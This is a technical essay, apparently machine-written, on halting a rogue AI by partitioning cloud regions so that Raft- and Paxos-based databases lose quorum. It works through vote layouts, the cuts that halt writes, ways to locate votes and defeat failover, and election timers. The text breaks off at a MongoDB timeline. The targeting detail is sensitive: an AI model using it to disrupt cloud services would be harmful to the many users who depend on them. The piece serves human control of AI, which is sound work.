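# Halting cloud services by partitioning regions: quorum loss in Paxos- and Raft-based systems

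## Why a replicated service stops writing when it loses its majority

Large online services keep copies of their important data on several servers, called replicas, so that the failure of one machine or building does not lose the data. In many databases and coordination services, a change takes effect only when a quorum, meaning more than half of the replicas, agrees to it. When a break in the network, called a partition, separates some replicas from the rest, any group too small to form a quorum stops accepting changes, even though its machines are working. Engineers call this quorum loss and usually treat it as an outage to prevent.

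Emergency planners have begun looking for ways to stop a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Several of their plans involve cutting networks. Would such a cut also freeze the services behind it, and could responders cause that on purpose?

None of three published proposals for halting AI lists quorum loss as an option. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) weighs three measures with global reach: nuclear detonations in space that damage electronics, an Internet shutdown, and AI tools that hunt the rogue system or starve it of computing power. It deliberately leaves out more local measures, including network segmentation and cutting power to data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis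 (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists emergency steps that include tracing a rogue AI to its hardware, identity checks at cloud providers, and shutting down parts of the electrical grid. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), identifies six sites where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Perez would give a public agency emergency authority to order infrastructure firms to interrupt specified activity.

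The omission matters because an Internet shutdown and a partition between replicas are different events. Vermeer's shutdown would target the public network's routing system, its domain name system, or the exchange points where networks meet. But Vermeer points out that large content companies also run private fibre and undersea cables that bypass the public exchanges. A provider with its own links could lose the public Internet without losing any quorum. Conversely, a cut in a provider's private links could stop a database from accepting writes while the public Internet kept working.

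There is some demand for working this out beforehand. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many players thought current capabilities were insufficient, and one of the players' three priorities was a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

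### Regions, zones and planes

Cloud providers group their data centres into geographic clusters called regions. A region usually contains several availability zones, which are sites with separate power, so that a fire or an electrical fault at one should spare the others. A customer or the provider can place a service's replicas in different zones of one region or in different regions. This placement determines which network breaks can disrupt the service. For example, five replicas spread across three zones of one region can still communicate with each other, and so keep their majority, if the connection between that region and the next breaks.

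Cloud engineers also separate the control plane from the data plane. The control plane creates and changes resources, such as by starting a virtual machine, attaching a disk to it, or changing who may log in. The data plane does the resources' ordinary work, such as running the virtual machine, reading and writing the disk, and passing traffic. A control plane has to record what it has done, so it normally depends on a store that accepts writes. A virtual machine that is already running may run for a long time without using that store.

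Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014) note in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* that large systems with a single leader, such as the file systems GFS and HDFS, typically use a separate replicated service, such as Chubby or ZooKeeper, to choose that leader and to keep configuration data that must survive a crash. The idea is attractive to anyone planning a halt because a storage system with thousands of machines may therefore depend, for some of its decisions, on a handful of servers that vote.

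### One write and one election

Raft is a consensus protocol, a set of rules by which replicas agree on one order of writes. Ongaro and Ousterhout's paper introduced it as an alternative that is easier to understand than Paxos, the older protocol that had dominated the field, so Raft is the better place to begin.

Every replica in Raft keeps a log, a numbered list of commands. If all replicas carry out the same commands in the same order, they end up with the same data. One replica, the leader, sets the order, and the others are its followers. Raft divides time into numbered terms. Each term begins with an election and has at most one leader. A replica that receives a message from an older term rejects it.

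For example, suppose a service has five replicas, A to E. A is the leader in term 7, and every log has forty entries. A client, meaning any program that uses the service, asks to change a value.

1. A appends the command to its own log as entry 41 and marks it with term 7.
2. A sends the entry to the other four, together with the number and term of the entry just before it. A follower that does not hold that earlier entry rejects the new one, and this check keeps the logs identical up to the last entry they share.
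3. B and C save the entry to disk and acknowledge it. With A's own copy, three of the five now hold it.
4. The entry counts as committed. A carries out the command and tells the client that it succeeded.
5. D and E may be slow or briefly out of reach. A resends the entry until they hold it as well.

The client gets no reply until step 4. A receives the command in step 1 and could execute it immediately, but the protocol requires it to wait for two other replicas. A partition stops writes by preventing that wait from ending.

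Suppose A crashes. A leader sends its followers regular messages called heartbeats, and a follower that receives none within a randomly chosen interval (Ongaro and Ousterhout suggest 150 to 300 milliseconds) starts an election. If C's timer runs out first, C moves to term 8, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each server gives at most one vote per term, to the first suitable candidate that asks, and refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. To judge this, it compares the terms of the two logs' last entries and, if those are equal, the lengths of the logs. C holds entry 41, so B, D and E can all vote for it. C needs two of their votes, plus its own, to become leader.

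If D's timer had run out first, while its log still ended at entry 40, D could not have won the election. B and C hold entry 41 and would have refused to vote for D, leaving it with at most its own vote and E's, one short of the three it needed. A server without entry 41 cannot win, so the entry that the client believes is saved is safe.

Each server saves its current term, vote and log to disk before it answers a request, so restarting it does not give it a second vote in the same term.

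### Five replicas cut into three and two

In the healthy group, A leads in term 7. A network partition then separates A, B and C from D and E. Servers on the same side can still reach one another, and nothing else fails.

The leader, A, can still reach B and C. It can place each new entry on three replicas, so it continues to commit writes, and clients that can reach it may not notice the partition. D and E stop receiving heartbeats. One of them starts an election, gets two votes and fails, then fails again in a higher term. It needs three votes, a majority of the full five-member cluster, because losing contact with the other servers does not change the cluster's membership.

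D and E cannot vote to make themselves a majority. Raft allows membership changes, but they need majorities of both the old and the new set of servers, and D and E are not a majority of the old set. An operator may be able to force the change by hand.

In the other case, the leader is in the minority. Suppose D is the leader in term 7 when the same partition separates D and E from A, B and C. A client near D sends a write, which D appends to its log and sends to E, and E saves it. The entry needs a third copy to commit, so D never commits it or confirms it to the client. Meanwhile, A, B and C elect a new leader in term 8 and continue committing writes. For a while two servers act as leader, but only the new one can commit anything. How long this lasts depends on timeouts and, in some systems, on leases, which are rights to act that expire unless renewed. When the network heals, D receives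 a message from term 8 and becomes a follower. The new leader then replaces D's uncommitted entry with its own, without losing any write the service had confirmed.

So a three-two cut halts D and E but leaves the service running, which seriously limits the scheme. To stop a five-replica service everywhere, responders have to leave every piece with fewer than three votes, for instance by cutting the group into two, two and one. A clean cut into two pieces can't stop the service while all five servers work, because one piece always has at least three. A group of four is easier to stop because it also needs three votes, and an even split leaves only two on each side.

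### Why two majorities must overlap

Everything above rests on one fact of arithmetic. Let a group have n replicas, and let P and Q be any two sets of them, each larger than n/2. The number of replicas that belong to both sets is

|P| + |Q| − |P ∪ Q|.

If P and Q are both majorities of n replicas, then |P| + |Q| is greater than n. Their union contains at most n replicas, so at least one replica belongs to both. With five replicas and majorities of three, the overlap is at least 3 + 3 − 5 = 1.

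The two sides of a partition share no replicas, but any two majorities of the replicas must share at least one. At most one side can therefore have a quorum, and possibly neither does.

The overlap between majorities protects old writes as well as preventing rival ones. Ongaro and Ousterhout prove by contradiction that once a leader has committed an entry from its own term, every later leader will hold that entry. Suppose the leader of term T commits an entry from that term, and the first later leader to lack it is the leader of term U. A majority stored the entry and a majority voted for the leader of term U, so one server, the shared voter, did both. It must have stored the entry before it voted, because after voting it would have been in term U and would have rejected a message from term T. It still held the entry when it voted, because every leader in between had the entry and followers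 delete only what conflicts with their leader's log.

The shared voter voted for the new leader, so the new leader's log was at least as up to date as the voter's. If the two logs ended in the same term, the new leader's log was at least as long and contained everything in the voter's log, including the committed entry. If the new leader's log ended in a later term, an earlier leader had created its last entry. That earlier leader held the committed entry, and by the check in step 2, any log that matches the earlier leader's log at that last entry also matches it everywhere before. In both cases the new leader has the committed entry, which contradicts the assumption that it lacks it.

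The proof covers only entries that a leader commits in its own term, because an entry from an earlier term can be overwritten even after a majority of servers hold it. Suppose a leader copies an entry to one other server out of five and crashes. A second leader takes over, saves a different entry at the same position on its own disk only, and crashes too. The first leader returns, wins a new election and copies its old entry to a third server. Three of the five servers now hold that entry, but if the first leader crashes again, the second could still win an election, since its last entry has a later term, and overwrite all three copies. Raft therefore never commits entries from earlier terms by counting their copies. It commits them indirectly, when a newer entry after them reaches a majority. An investigator who examined the disks of a halted service could therefore find an entry on three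 of five replicas that the service had never committed.

### The same overlap in Paxos

Leslie Lamport's Paxos provides the same guarantee in a different way. In its basic form, the servers agree on a single decision, such as which command goes at position 41. Any server may make a proposal, and each proposal has a unique number.

In the first phase, the proposer sends a proposal number to the replicas and asks for a promise. A replica that has not already promised a higher number agrees to ignore all lower ones and reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted, if any. Once a majority has promised, the second phase begins, and the proposer asks the replicas to accept a value. If any replies reported an accepted proposal, the proposer must use the value from the highest-numbered one; otherwise it may use its own. A replica accepts unless it has meanwhile promised a higher number.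 The decision is final once a majority has accepted the same proposal.

Suppose a majority of replicas has accepted the value "blue" in proposal 5, and a proposer tries to propose "green" as proposal 6. It needs promises from a majority, and at least one replica in that majority accepted proposal 5. That replica must have accepted it before promising number 6, because afterwards it would have ignored proposal 5. Its reply therefore reports "blue", and no reply can report a proposal numbered above 5, so the proposer has to propose "blue" instead. The same reasoning applies to every later proposal, because each proposer gets a reply from at least one replica that accepted proposal 5 or a later one, and all of those proposals carry "blue".

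Both phases of Paxos need a majority. If a partition isolates two of five replicas, they can exchange promises but cannot collect the three needed to start the second phase. A proposer on their side that had already finished the first phase before the partition cannot finish the second.

Real systems run Paxos repeatedly to build a log, usually with a stable leader so that most writes can skip the first phase. Ongaro and Ousterhout found no widely agreed algorithm for this extended version. Implementers start from Paxos, run into difficulties and end up with something quite different, and the developers of Chubby admitted that their final system would rest on an unproven protocol. Any product faithfully based on Paxos can reasonably be expected to stop writing without a quorum, but how soon it stops and what else it does in the meantime depend on the product, not just the theory.

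### The CAP theorem

No protocol can keep both sides of a partition writing and still give everyone a single, correct copy of the data, and the proof is short. A vendor therefore cannot remove the halt through better design without giving up that single copy.

The CAP theorem, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance, began as a conjecture by Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in 2000. Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved it in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. People often summarise it as "choose two of the three", which is misleading. The theorem concerns a single piece of data that clients can read and write, and it depends on how one defines the three terms.

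Consistency here means the service behaves as if there were one copy of the data. Every operation appears to take effect at a single instant between the request and the response, so a read that starts after a write finishes returns the value of that write or of a later one. Availability, in Gilbert and Lynch's definition, means every request to a server that has not failed gets a response. Partition tolerance means the service must meet its guarantees even when the network loses any number of messages between one group of servers and another. By the theorem, no service can guarantee both consistency and availability on a network that may lose messages in this way.

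The proof assumes that the servers are in two groups and that the network loses every message between them. The data starts with the value 0. A client writes 1 to a server in the first group. Availability requires a response, so the server must eventually confirm the write without hearing from the second group. A client then reads from a server in the second group, which must also respond. No message from the first group has reached this server, so its state is the same as if the write had never happened, and it returns 0 even though consistency requires 1.

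This argument does not depend on votes, leaders or logs, so it applies to future protocols as well as existing ones. During a partition, a service that keeps its data consistent has to leave some requests unanswered on at least one side.

However, a responder cannot conclude from the theorem that a partition will halt a service. The theorem uses a very strict definition of availability, under which a service is unavailable if A, B and C answer every request but D and E answer none, even if most customers never notice. Some services are also designed to accept writes on both sides of a partition and reconcile the differences afterwards, so a partition does not halt them. Many large services mix the two approaches, for example with strict consistency rules for payments and looser ones for shopping baskets.

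### A halt that leaves the machines on

Raft and Paxos guarantee safety even in conditions where they cannot guarantee liveness. Safety here means that two replicas never carry out different commands at the same position in the log. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, such as a client's write going through. Ongaro and Ousterhout require safety to hold without relying on clocks, despite delays, partitions, and lost, duplicated or reordered messages. To make progress, the system also needs a majority of servers that are running and can reach one another, and messages that travel quickly enough for a leader to remain in place.

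When a replicated service loses its quorum, it can no longer make progress, but its safety guarantees still hold. This makes quorum loss an unusually safe way to stop, at least for the data. Confirmed writes survive, the two sides do not diverge, and when the links return the replicas can elect a leader and resume where they stopped. Cutting power to a data centre offers no such assurance about whatever its machines held in memory. The guarantees assume that replicas follow the protocol, so they do not cover servers that send false votes, as they might if an intruder controlled them.

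But the halt only blocks writes. D and E still have power and keep calling elections they cannot win, and the other machines on their side of the partition keep running too. Virtual machines that were already running continue to run, and a program inside one stops only when it needs a write that the halted store cannot confirm. An AI model already loaded into memory may not need one for some time. Vermeer similarly concludes that shutting down the Internet would contain a rogue AI but not eradicate it, which would require some other means. Of Perez's six sites, only intervening at the power supply cuts electricity to the machines. Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need and will not undo anything the agent has already done elsewhere.

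## Locating the votes and working out which cut halts a service

Whether a cut between regions stops a service depends on how many votes each region holds, and many copies of the data have no vote. Spanner, Google's distributed database, has a layout called nam-eur-asia1 with copies in the United States, Belgium and Taiwan. According to Google Cloud's *Instance configurations*, its five votes are all in Iowa, Oklahoma and South Carolina, and the copies in Belgium and Taiwan only serve reads. If responders severed every cable under the Atlantic and the Pacific, programs in the United States could still write to such a database, but programs in Europe and Asia could not.

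A planner therefore needs a list of votes by region before choosing what to cut. The vendor's documentation sometimes has enough information to make one. Otherwise, someone with access to the installation has to check where the votes are.

### Where four products keep their votes

etcd is a small store for configuration and coordination data, and it uses Raft. Each member of an etcd cluster has one vote, and the operator can put the members anywhere, so knowing that a service runs on etcd reveals nothing about where its votes are. The operator can print the list of members with a single command, which etcd's administration guide names as "member list", and match their addresses to regions. According to etcd's *FAQ*, five members are enough in most cases and a cluster should probably have no more than seven. Members in different regions protect the cluster against the loss of a data centre,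 but writes then have to wait for replies from another site, and with etcd's default timers the longer delays may set off frequent elections.

Spanner customers choose from a fixed set of layouts. They can add read-only copies to some layouts, but they cannot rearrange the votes within a layout.

- A regional layout has three voting replicas, each in a different zone of one region, and a write needs two of them.
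- A multi-region layout normally has two voting replicas in each of two regions and a witness, a site that votes but holds little or no data, in a third. A write needs three of the five votes. The voting regions are usually less than a thousand miles apart, because distance slows every write.
- A dual-region layout keeps all the data in one country. The German version has three votes in Berlin and three in Frankfurt, and a write needs at least two from each city.

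According to Google Cloud's documentation, Spanner's administrative interface reports whether each layout forms its quorum in one region, in exactly two, or across several, so a customer with hundreds of databases does not have to look this up by hand.

CockroachDB, a database from Cockroach Labs, splits its tables into pieces called ranges, each a separate Raft group. Cockroach Labs' *Multi-Region Survival Goals* describes two settings. The default aims to survive the loss of a zone. According to an older version of the guide, this setting puts all three of a range's votes in one home region and gives the other regions copies without votes. A customer who wants the database to survive the loss of a whole region can change the setting, and in a cluster of three regions each range then has five votes, split 2-2-1.

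Two ranges in one installation can have their votes in different places. According to Cockroach Labs, CockroachDB's SHOW RANGES command lists the servers that hold each range's votes and the location of every replica. In Cockroach Labs' sample output, a range that begins with records for Amsterdam has its three votes in three zones of a single European region. Another range has one vote each in the eastern United States, the western United States and Europe. A cut across the Atlantic would leave all of the Amsterdam range's votes in Europe and two of the other range's three votes in the United States.

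DynamoDB is a database service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Two of its engineers, Somu Perianayagam and Amrith Kumar, described it in a conference talk, and Kazuya published a machine transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. DynamoDB stores three copies of an ordinary table in three zones of one region, and a write has to reach two of them. A customer can extend the table to other regions, making it a global table. In the default mode, every region then accepts writes independently and passes them on afterwards, so cutting the links between regions would not stop those writes.

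Global tables also have a strongly consistent mode, which AWS introduced in June 2025. According to AWS's *Using DynamoDB global tables*, a table in this mode occupies exactly three regions, and each region accepts writes only while it can reach at least one of the other two. The third region may hold a full copy or a witness. The witness does not appear in the customer's account, so a responder working from an inventory of the account would miss one of the three votes. The DescribeTable command does report the witness's region.

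The regions are easy to guess. AWS's *How DynamoDB global tables work* lists three permitted sets, and a table cannot mix them. The American set contains only Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, and the Asian set only Tokyo, Seoul and Osaka, so anyone who knows that an American table uses the strong mode knows where all its votes are. The European set has four regions, and the customer chooses three.

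Counting the target service's votes may not be enough, because the service may depend on votes elsewhere. For years CockroachDB kept the health records of every server in one range, and most of the leases in the cluster depended on that range. A table with all its votes in Frankfurt could therefore stop if the range's votes were in America and Frankfurt lost contact with them. Cockroach Labs' *Scalable Leader Leases for Distributed SQL Databases* (2026) describes this as a single point of failure and presents a replacement in which servers check one another's health directly. Cockroach Labs says the replacement arrived in version 25.2, so the same cut can affect old and new installations differently. Votes may also be somewhere other than where the design put them, as they were in Google's Paris region.

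### How many services have a quorum that spans regions

If all of a service's votes are in one region, a cut between regions leaves the quorum intact and only keeps clients outside the region from using the service. This is true of regional Spanner, ordinary DynamoDB tables and CockroachDB with its default setting, and it is a serious objection to the whole scheme. To stop such a service with a network cut, responders would have to separate the region's three zones from one another.

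The vendors' defaults and restrictions suggest that single-region quorums are the normal case, though the guides from Google Cloud, AWS and Cockroach Labs contain no figures for how many databases use each layout. CockroachDB keeps a range's votes in one region by default, even when the database covers several. DynamoDB's strong mode is recent, and a customer can turn it on only for an empty table, so the many tables that already held data in 2025 could not switch directly. The mode also lacks features that some applications need, such as transactions. Google offers dual-region and multi-region layouts only in Spanner's most expensive edition.

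Distance explains this pattern, because when the quorum spans regions, each write waits for at least one round trip to another region. Perianayagam put the delay for a write from Virginia at about twenty milliseconds to Ohio and a couple of hundred to Tokyo. Many applications write often enough for that delay to matter, and their owners may accept the occasional regional outage instead.

But defaults are indirect evidence, and they indicate how many databases have a quorum across regions, not how important those databases are. The customers who pay for such a quorum are presumably those whom an outage would hurt most. A bank's ledger or a provider's own identity system could have one even if most databases do not, so a planner has to check the particular services in question.

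### The halting rule

Suppose a service has V votes, a write needs a majority of them, and the membership stays fixed. After a cut, sort the regions into connected groups, meaning sets of regions that can still exchange messages by any route. The service halts everywhere only if every connected group holds fewer than

⌊V/2⌋ + 1

votes, where ⌊V/2⌋ means V/2 rounded down. If any group reaches that number, it can keep writing, and the cut has merely moved the service. In the table below, each layout gives the number of votes in each region.

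| Votes by region | Votes needed | Effect of isolating one region | Smallest cut between regions that halts all writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Writes continue inside it | None |
| 1-1-1 | 2 | The other two continue with 2 votes | All three links |
| 2-2-1 | 3 | The other two continue with 3 or 4 votes | All three links |
| 3-1-1 | 3 | The region with 3 votes continues | None |
| 2-2 | 3 | Both regions stop | The one link |
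| 1-1-1-1-1 | 3 | The other four continue with 4 votes | Any cut that leaves no more than two regions connected |

DynamoDB's strong mode is a real example of 1-1-1. Perianayagam explained that if only the link between Virginia and Ohio breaks, data for Ohio travels through Oregon, writes slow down, and all three regions stay available. If Ohio loses both its links, Ohio stops and the other two regions continue. AWS sells a testing service that simulates this second case by pausing replication to and from one region, so customers can rehearse it without touching the network. To halt the table everywhere, responders would have to cut all three links, which they could do by isolating any two regions, since the third would then have no partner.

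The 2-2-1 layout has two more votes than the 1-1-1 layout, but the same cut halts both. In each layout, any two regions hold a majority and no region holds one alone. Multi-region Spanner and CockroachDB with regional survival are therefore as hard to halt as DynamoDB's strong mode.

With 3-1-1, the three votes in the large region form a quorum even when that region is isolated, so responders would have to cut inside it as well. If its three votes are in three zones, they could isolate the region from the other two regions and separate one of its zones from the rest, including that zone's links to the outside. This would leave two votes in the rest of the region, one in the separated zone and at most two outside. If the separated zone kept its outside links, it could join the other two regions and make three votes.

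A single cut can halt a service with a 2-2 layout, but such layouts are unusual. etcd's developers recommend an odd number of members, because a cluster of four survives no more failures than a cluster of three. The closest commercial example is Spanner's dual-region layout, where a write needs two votes from each region, so neither region can commit writes alone. Google advises customers who see two healthy regions but no joint quorum to fail over to the default leader region, which changes the rules so that this region's votes suffice. The change usually takes less than a minute. Google's automatic failover, which responds to regional outages, may take up to 45 minutes because it first gathers evidence that a whole region is failing. A halt that needs only one cut could therefore end within minutes unless responders also prevented the failover.

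With five regions of one vote each, responders can isolate any three regions or split the five into groups of two, two and one. That split leaves only two of the ten pairs of regions able to communicate.

etcd's FAQ claims that an odd number of members guarantees a majority on some side of any network partition. That holds for a break into two pieces but not for a break into three. The older etcd guide had it right with "almost always".

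Crashed members still count towards V, so if the witness in a 2-2-1 layout is already down, a single cut between the two larger regions stops both. Responders cannot rely on this. If each server is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the five is down only about 5% of the time, and it may not be the witness.

The database may also repair itself between cuts. When a server stops responding, CockroachDB begins copying that server's data to other servers. Suppose responders isolate the region with one vote in a 2-2-1 layout and need several hours to arrange the next cut. By then, the remaining four members may have agreed to replace the missing vote with one in a region they can still reach. The layout would then be 3-2, and after a cut between those two regions, the one with three votes would still have a quorum. Some other systems shrink their membership automatically,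 with a similar result. If a halt requires several cuts, responders should make them at almost the same time.

### What it takes to cut one link

In this arithmetic, a "link" means all the paths between two regions, and large providers build many. In a 2017 account of Spanner's record, Eric Brewer, then a vice-president at Google, wrote that its traffic ran only over routers and links that Google controlled, except for connections to remote customers. Each data centre typically had at least three independent fibres into that network, so cutting one did not normally cause a partition. Brewer thought the main danger was a bad configuration change or software upgrade that disabled many paths at once.

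Brewer attributed 7.6% of Spanner's internal incidents to the network, 52.5% to users' mistakes, such as overload and misconfiguration, and 13.3% to software bugs. Individual data centres and regions had sometimes lost contact with the rest of the network, but no large set of clusters had ever separated from another large set, and no Spanner quorum had ever been on the minority side of a partition. The percentages count incidents regardless of the damage they did and describe one company's internal use almost ten years ago.

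Accidents of this kind usually isolate one site, and a 2-2-1 layout can survive that. For the service to halt, the network must split into several pieces, which Google had apparently never seen happen by chance at that scale. Responders therefore can't use past accidents to predict how Spanner would behave. They would probably also need the provider's cooperation, because it is far more practical to close every path between two regions by changing the routing configuration than by finding and cutting the fibres.

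### A database made of many small groups

Large databases usually divide their data into shards, such as CockroachDB's ranges, each with its own replicas and quorum. A cut can therefore halt some shards while others keep running.

Suppose a database runs in five regions, A to E. Each shard has three replicas, each in a different region, and needs two votes to write. The shards are spread evenly over the ten possible sets of three regions. Responders split the network into AB, CD and E.

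A shard halts only if its three replicas are in three different pieces of the network. Such a triple has one region from AB, one from CD, and E, which gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 possibilities: ACE, ADE, BCE and BDE. Every other triple contains both A and B or both C and D, and that pair is a quorum. So four shards in ten halt, whereas the same split would completely stop a service with a single group of five votes, one in each region.

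If the connected pieces contain g₁, g₂, g₃, … regions, the number of halted triples is the sum of gᵢ × gⱼ × gₖ over every choice of three different pieces. A cut into two pieces halts nothing, because the sum needs at least three. Isolating D and E from each other and from ABC halts three of the ten triples. Isolating three regions and leaving one pair connected halts seven, so a single surviving link lets 30% of the shards keep accepting writes. All ten halt only if all five regions are separate.

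A program inside one of the pieces can write to fewer shards than the total that survive, because it cannot reach those whose quorum is in another piece. A program in A can still write to the shards on ABC, ABD and ABE, which are three in ten. A program in C or D can also write to three in ten, and one in E to none. Many operations change several shards at once. Brewer explained that in Spanner such a transaction completes only if every shard it touches has a leader and a quorum on the same side of the partition. If a transaction started in A touches two shards at random, its chance of success is about 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. An application can therefore become useless while most of its shards still accept writes somewhere.

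This does not halt the database. A program that keeps its important records in one well-placed shard would be unaffected, so responders who wanted to stop it would need that shard's layout rather than an average.

### When the quorum is not a simple majority

The halting rule assumes that electing a leader and committing a write both take a majority. Neither has to. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, set out the conditions for a version of Raft in which the two numbers differ. Let N be the number of replicas, c the number that must store a write before it commits, and e the number of votes that a new leader needs. The system is safe if

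c + e > N and 2e > N.

The first condition keeps the overlap that protects committed writes, and the second prevents two leaders from winning the same election. Neither requires two commit quorums to overlap, so c can be less than a majority if e is large enough. Engineers call these flexible quorums.

Suppose a service has five replicas, one in each of regions A to E, and needs c = 2 replicas to commit a write and e = 4 votes to elect a leader. The leader is in A, and responders split the network into AB, CD and E. This would halt ordinary Raft, which needs three of the five replicas, but here writes continue in AB because the leader can still reach B. If the leader had been in E, the same cut would have halted the service, because the leader could not have committed writes and no group would have had the four votes to elect another. The service would also halt if the leader in A crashed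 during the partition.

The service is much easier to stop when committing a write takes four votes (c = 4) and electing a leader takes three (e = 3). After a three-two cut, the three replicas can elect a leader, but it can't commit anything without a fourth replica. A planner therefore has to know both c and e, and also where the leader is if c is smaller than e. In that case, the service halts only if the leader's piece has fewer than c votes and no piece can both elect a leader and commit that leader's writes.

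*CD-Raft* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol with quorums at two levels, designed to speed up writes between distant sites. In a test across three Chinese cities with equal numbers of reads and writes, the prototype reduced average delay by about 33% compared with Raft. Each site, called a domain, has several servers and its own leader, and one of these leaders is also the Global Leader for the whole system. A write commits once a majority of servers in the Global Leader's domain and a majority in one other domain have stored it. The leaders of all domains but one must take part in electing a new Global Leader.

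In a system of three domains, this gives the same answer as 1-1-1. With more domains, some cuts halt only ordinary Raft and others halt only CD-Raft. For example, if four domains have three servers each and a cut leaves two domains on each side, ordinary Raft halts because it needs seven of the twelve servers and each side has six. CD-Raft can continue to commit writes on the side with the Global Leader.

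Suppose there are five such domains and responders isolate two of them completely. The three that remain connected have nine of the fifteen servers, so ordinary Raft continues. But CD-Raft needs four domains to elect a Global Leader, so the whole system halts if the old one was in either isolated domain. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that the system becomes unavailable only when the Global Leader's domain and another domain fail together. The Global Leader may move, however, because CD-Raft regularly recalculates the best place for it from the pattern of requests. In the experiments it did so every hundred round trips between domains, which is a matter of seconds.

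The database Aerospike has run for years on rules that depart further from the majority of a fixed group. Gooding, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *LARK*, describe them. In its strongly consistent mode, Aerospike decides whether a shard may accept writes by looking at the whole cluster as well as at the shard's own replicas. It keeps a roster of all the database's servers, and each shard has a few assigned replicas among them, one of which ranks first. After a network break, a connected group of servers may write to a shard if any one of four conditions holds:

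1. The group contains more than half of the roster, and the number of missing servers is smaller than the number of replicas per shard.
2. The group contains all of the shard's assigned replicas.
3. The group contains more than half of the roster, at least one of the shard's assigned replicas, and at least one server with the latest version of every record in the shard.
4. The group contains exactly half of the roster, the shard's first-ranked replica, and at least one server with the latest version of every record.

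With one server in each of the regions A to E and three replicas per shard, the same split into AB, CD and E halts every shard. No piece has more than half of the five servers, none can have exactly half, and none can hold all three replicas of a shard. If each shard needed only a majority of its own replicas, four in ten would halt.

With two replicas per shard the result changes, because condition 2 can now apply. A shard with its replicas in A and B continues in AB, and one with its replicas in C and D continues in CD. Those are two of the ten possible pairs, so the split halts eight shards in ten. If the network instead divides into ABC and DE, a shard with its replicas in D and E can keep writing in DE, even though DE is the minority side. This is safe because every condition requires at least one of the shard's assigned replicas, and ABC has none.

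An even split does not stop Aerospike either, although it stops a 2-2 layout. With four servers, two replicas per shard, and a cut that leaves two servers on each side, condition 4 lets each shard continue on whichever side has its first-ranked replica, provided the replicas were up to date before the cut. Programs on either side can write to only some of the shards, but no shard halts on both sides. Gooding and colleagues calculate that their rules make shards about three times less likely to be unavailable than majority voting does with two replicas, and ten times less likely with three. Their comparison assumes that servers fail independently, which is not what happens in a deliberate cut between regions.

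## What happens in the seconds and minutes after the cut

A cut almost immediately stops a leader on the minority side from confirming new writes, but the servers usually take one to 30 seconds to react. Until they do, that leader can keep accepting writes it cannot commit, and it may answer reads with old data. Its clients may notice only slow replies. Responders who wait for error messages will therefore learn late whether the cut had any effect, and in the first seconds they cannot tell a halt from an ordinary change of leader.

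The effect on clients depends mostly on which side of the partition the leader was on. In the earlier five-replica example, A, B and C are on one side and D and E are on the other. If A is the leader, most clients see little disruption. etcd's *Failure modes* treats this case as the failure of a few followers. Clients connected to D and E lose their connections, and their software should switch to other members, which then carry more load. Clients with no route to A's side cannot write.

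Writes may slow down even on A's side. A needs two acknowledgements for each write. Before the cut it could use the fastest two of four, but now it needs both B and C, so a slow disk on either one delays every write.

If D is the leader, the outcome depends on timers.

### How long replicas wait before reacting

A server that stops receiving messages from another cannot determine whether the cause is a crash, a broken cable or a late reply, so it waits before acting. The wait must be long enough that a slow spell on the network doesn't cause a needless election, but a longer wait also leaves the service without a leader for longer after a real failure.

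etcd's *Tuning* recommends an election timeout of at least ten times the round trip between members. The default is one second, with a heartbeat every tenth of a second. But a round trip between the United States and Japan takes about 350 to 400 milliseconds, so a cluster spanning the Pacific would need a timeout of about four seconds. Services with votes in several regions, the only ones that a cut between regions can halt, are therefore likely to react more slowly than the defaults suggest. Davis, Demirbas and Deng (2025), in *LeaseGuard*, give one to ten seconds as the typical range in production, with CockroachDB at nine.

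MongoDB, whose replicas follow a variant of Raft, waits ten seconds by default, according to its *Self-Managed Replica Set Configuration*. Spanner uses a leader lease, and a replica that knows of a current lease neither starts an election nor votes in one until the lease expires, according to Davis and colleagues. Dan McGrath put the usual lease at ten seconds in an answer on Stack Overflow. This is informal evidence, but the order of magnitude is right.

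ZooKeeper's session timeout, which is separate from elections, is how long the servers can receive nothing from a client before they end its session. The *ZooKeeper Administrator's Guide* gives default limits for this timeout of 2 and 20 ticks, a tick being ZooKeeper's basic unit of time. Apache ZooKeeper's sample configuration uses a two-second tick, so the timeout can range from 4 to 40 seconds. A separate limit lets the leader drop followers that fall too far behind, and the sample sets it at two ticks, or four seconds.

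Patroni, a failover manager for PostgreSQL, runs outside the database and selects the leading server. That server holds a lock that expires after 30 seconds unless Patroni renews it. According to Patroni's *Dynamic Configuration Settings*, Patroni checks the cluster every 10 seconds and ignores network trouble that lasts less than 10 seconds.

| Product | Timer | Documented or reported value | What can happen when it runs out |
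|---|---|---|---|
| etcd | Election timeout | 1 s by default, 50 s at most | A follower starts an election |
| MongoDB | Election timeout | 10 s by default | A follower starts an election |
| Spanner | Leader lease | About 10 s | The replicas can elect another leader |
| ZooKeeper | Client session timeout | 4 to 40 s with a two-second tick | The servers end the client's session |
| Patroni | Leader lock's time to live | 30 s by default | Another server can take over |

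Operators can change most of these values, so a planner should read them from the installation itself.

### The first twelve seconds in a MongoDB cluster

MongoDB's *Replica Set Elections* gives enough timing details to work through one example. In this example, the five replicas are MongoDB servers with default settings and one vote each. D is the leader, which MongoDB calls the primary, and the cut happens at zero seconds.

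- **0 s.** D loses contact with A, B and C and can no longer commit a write.
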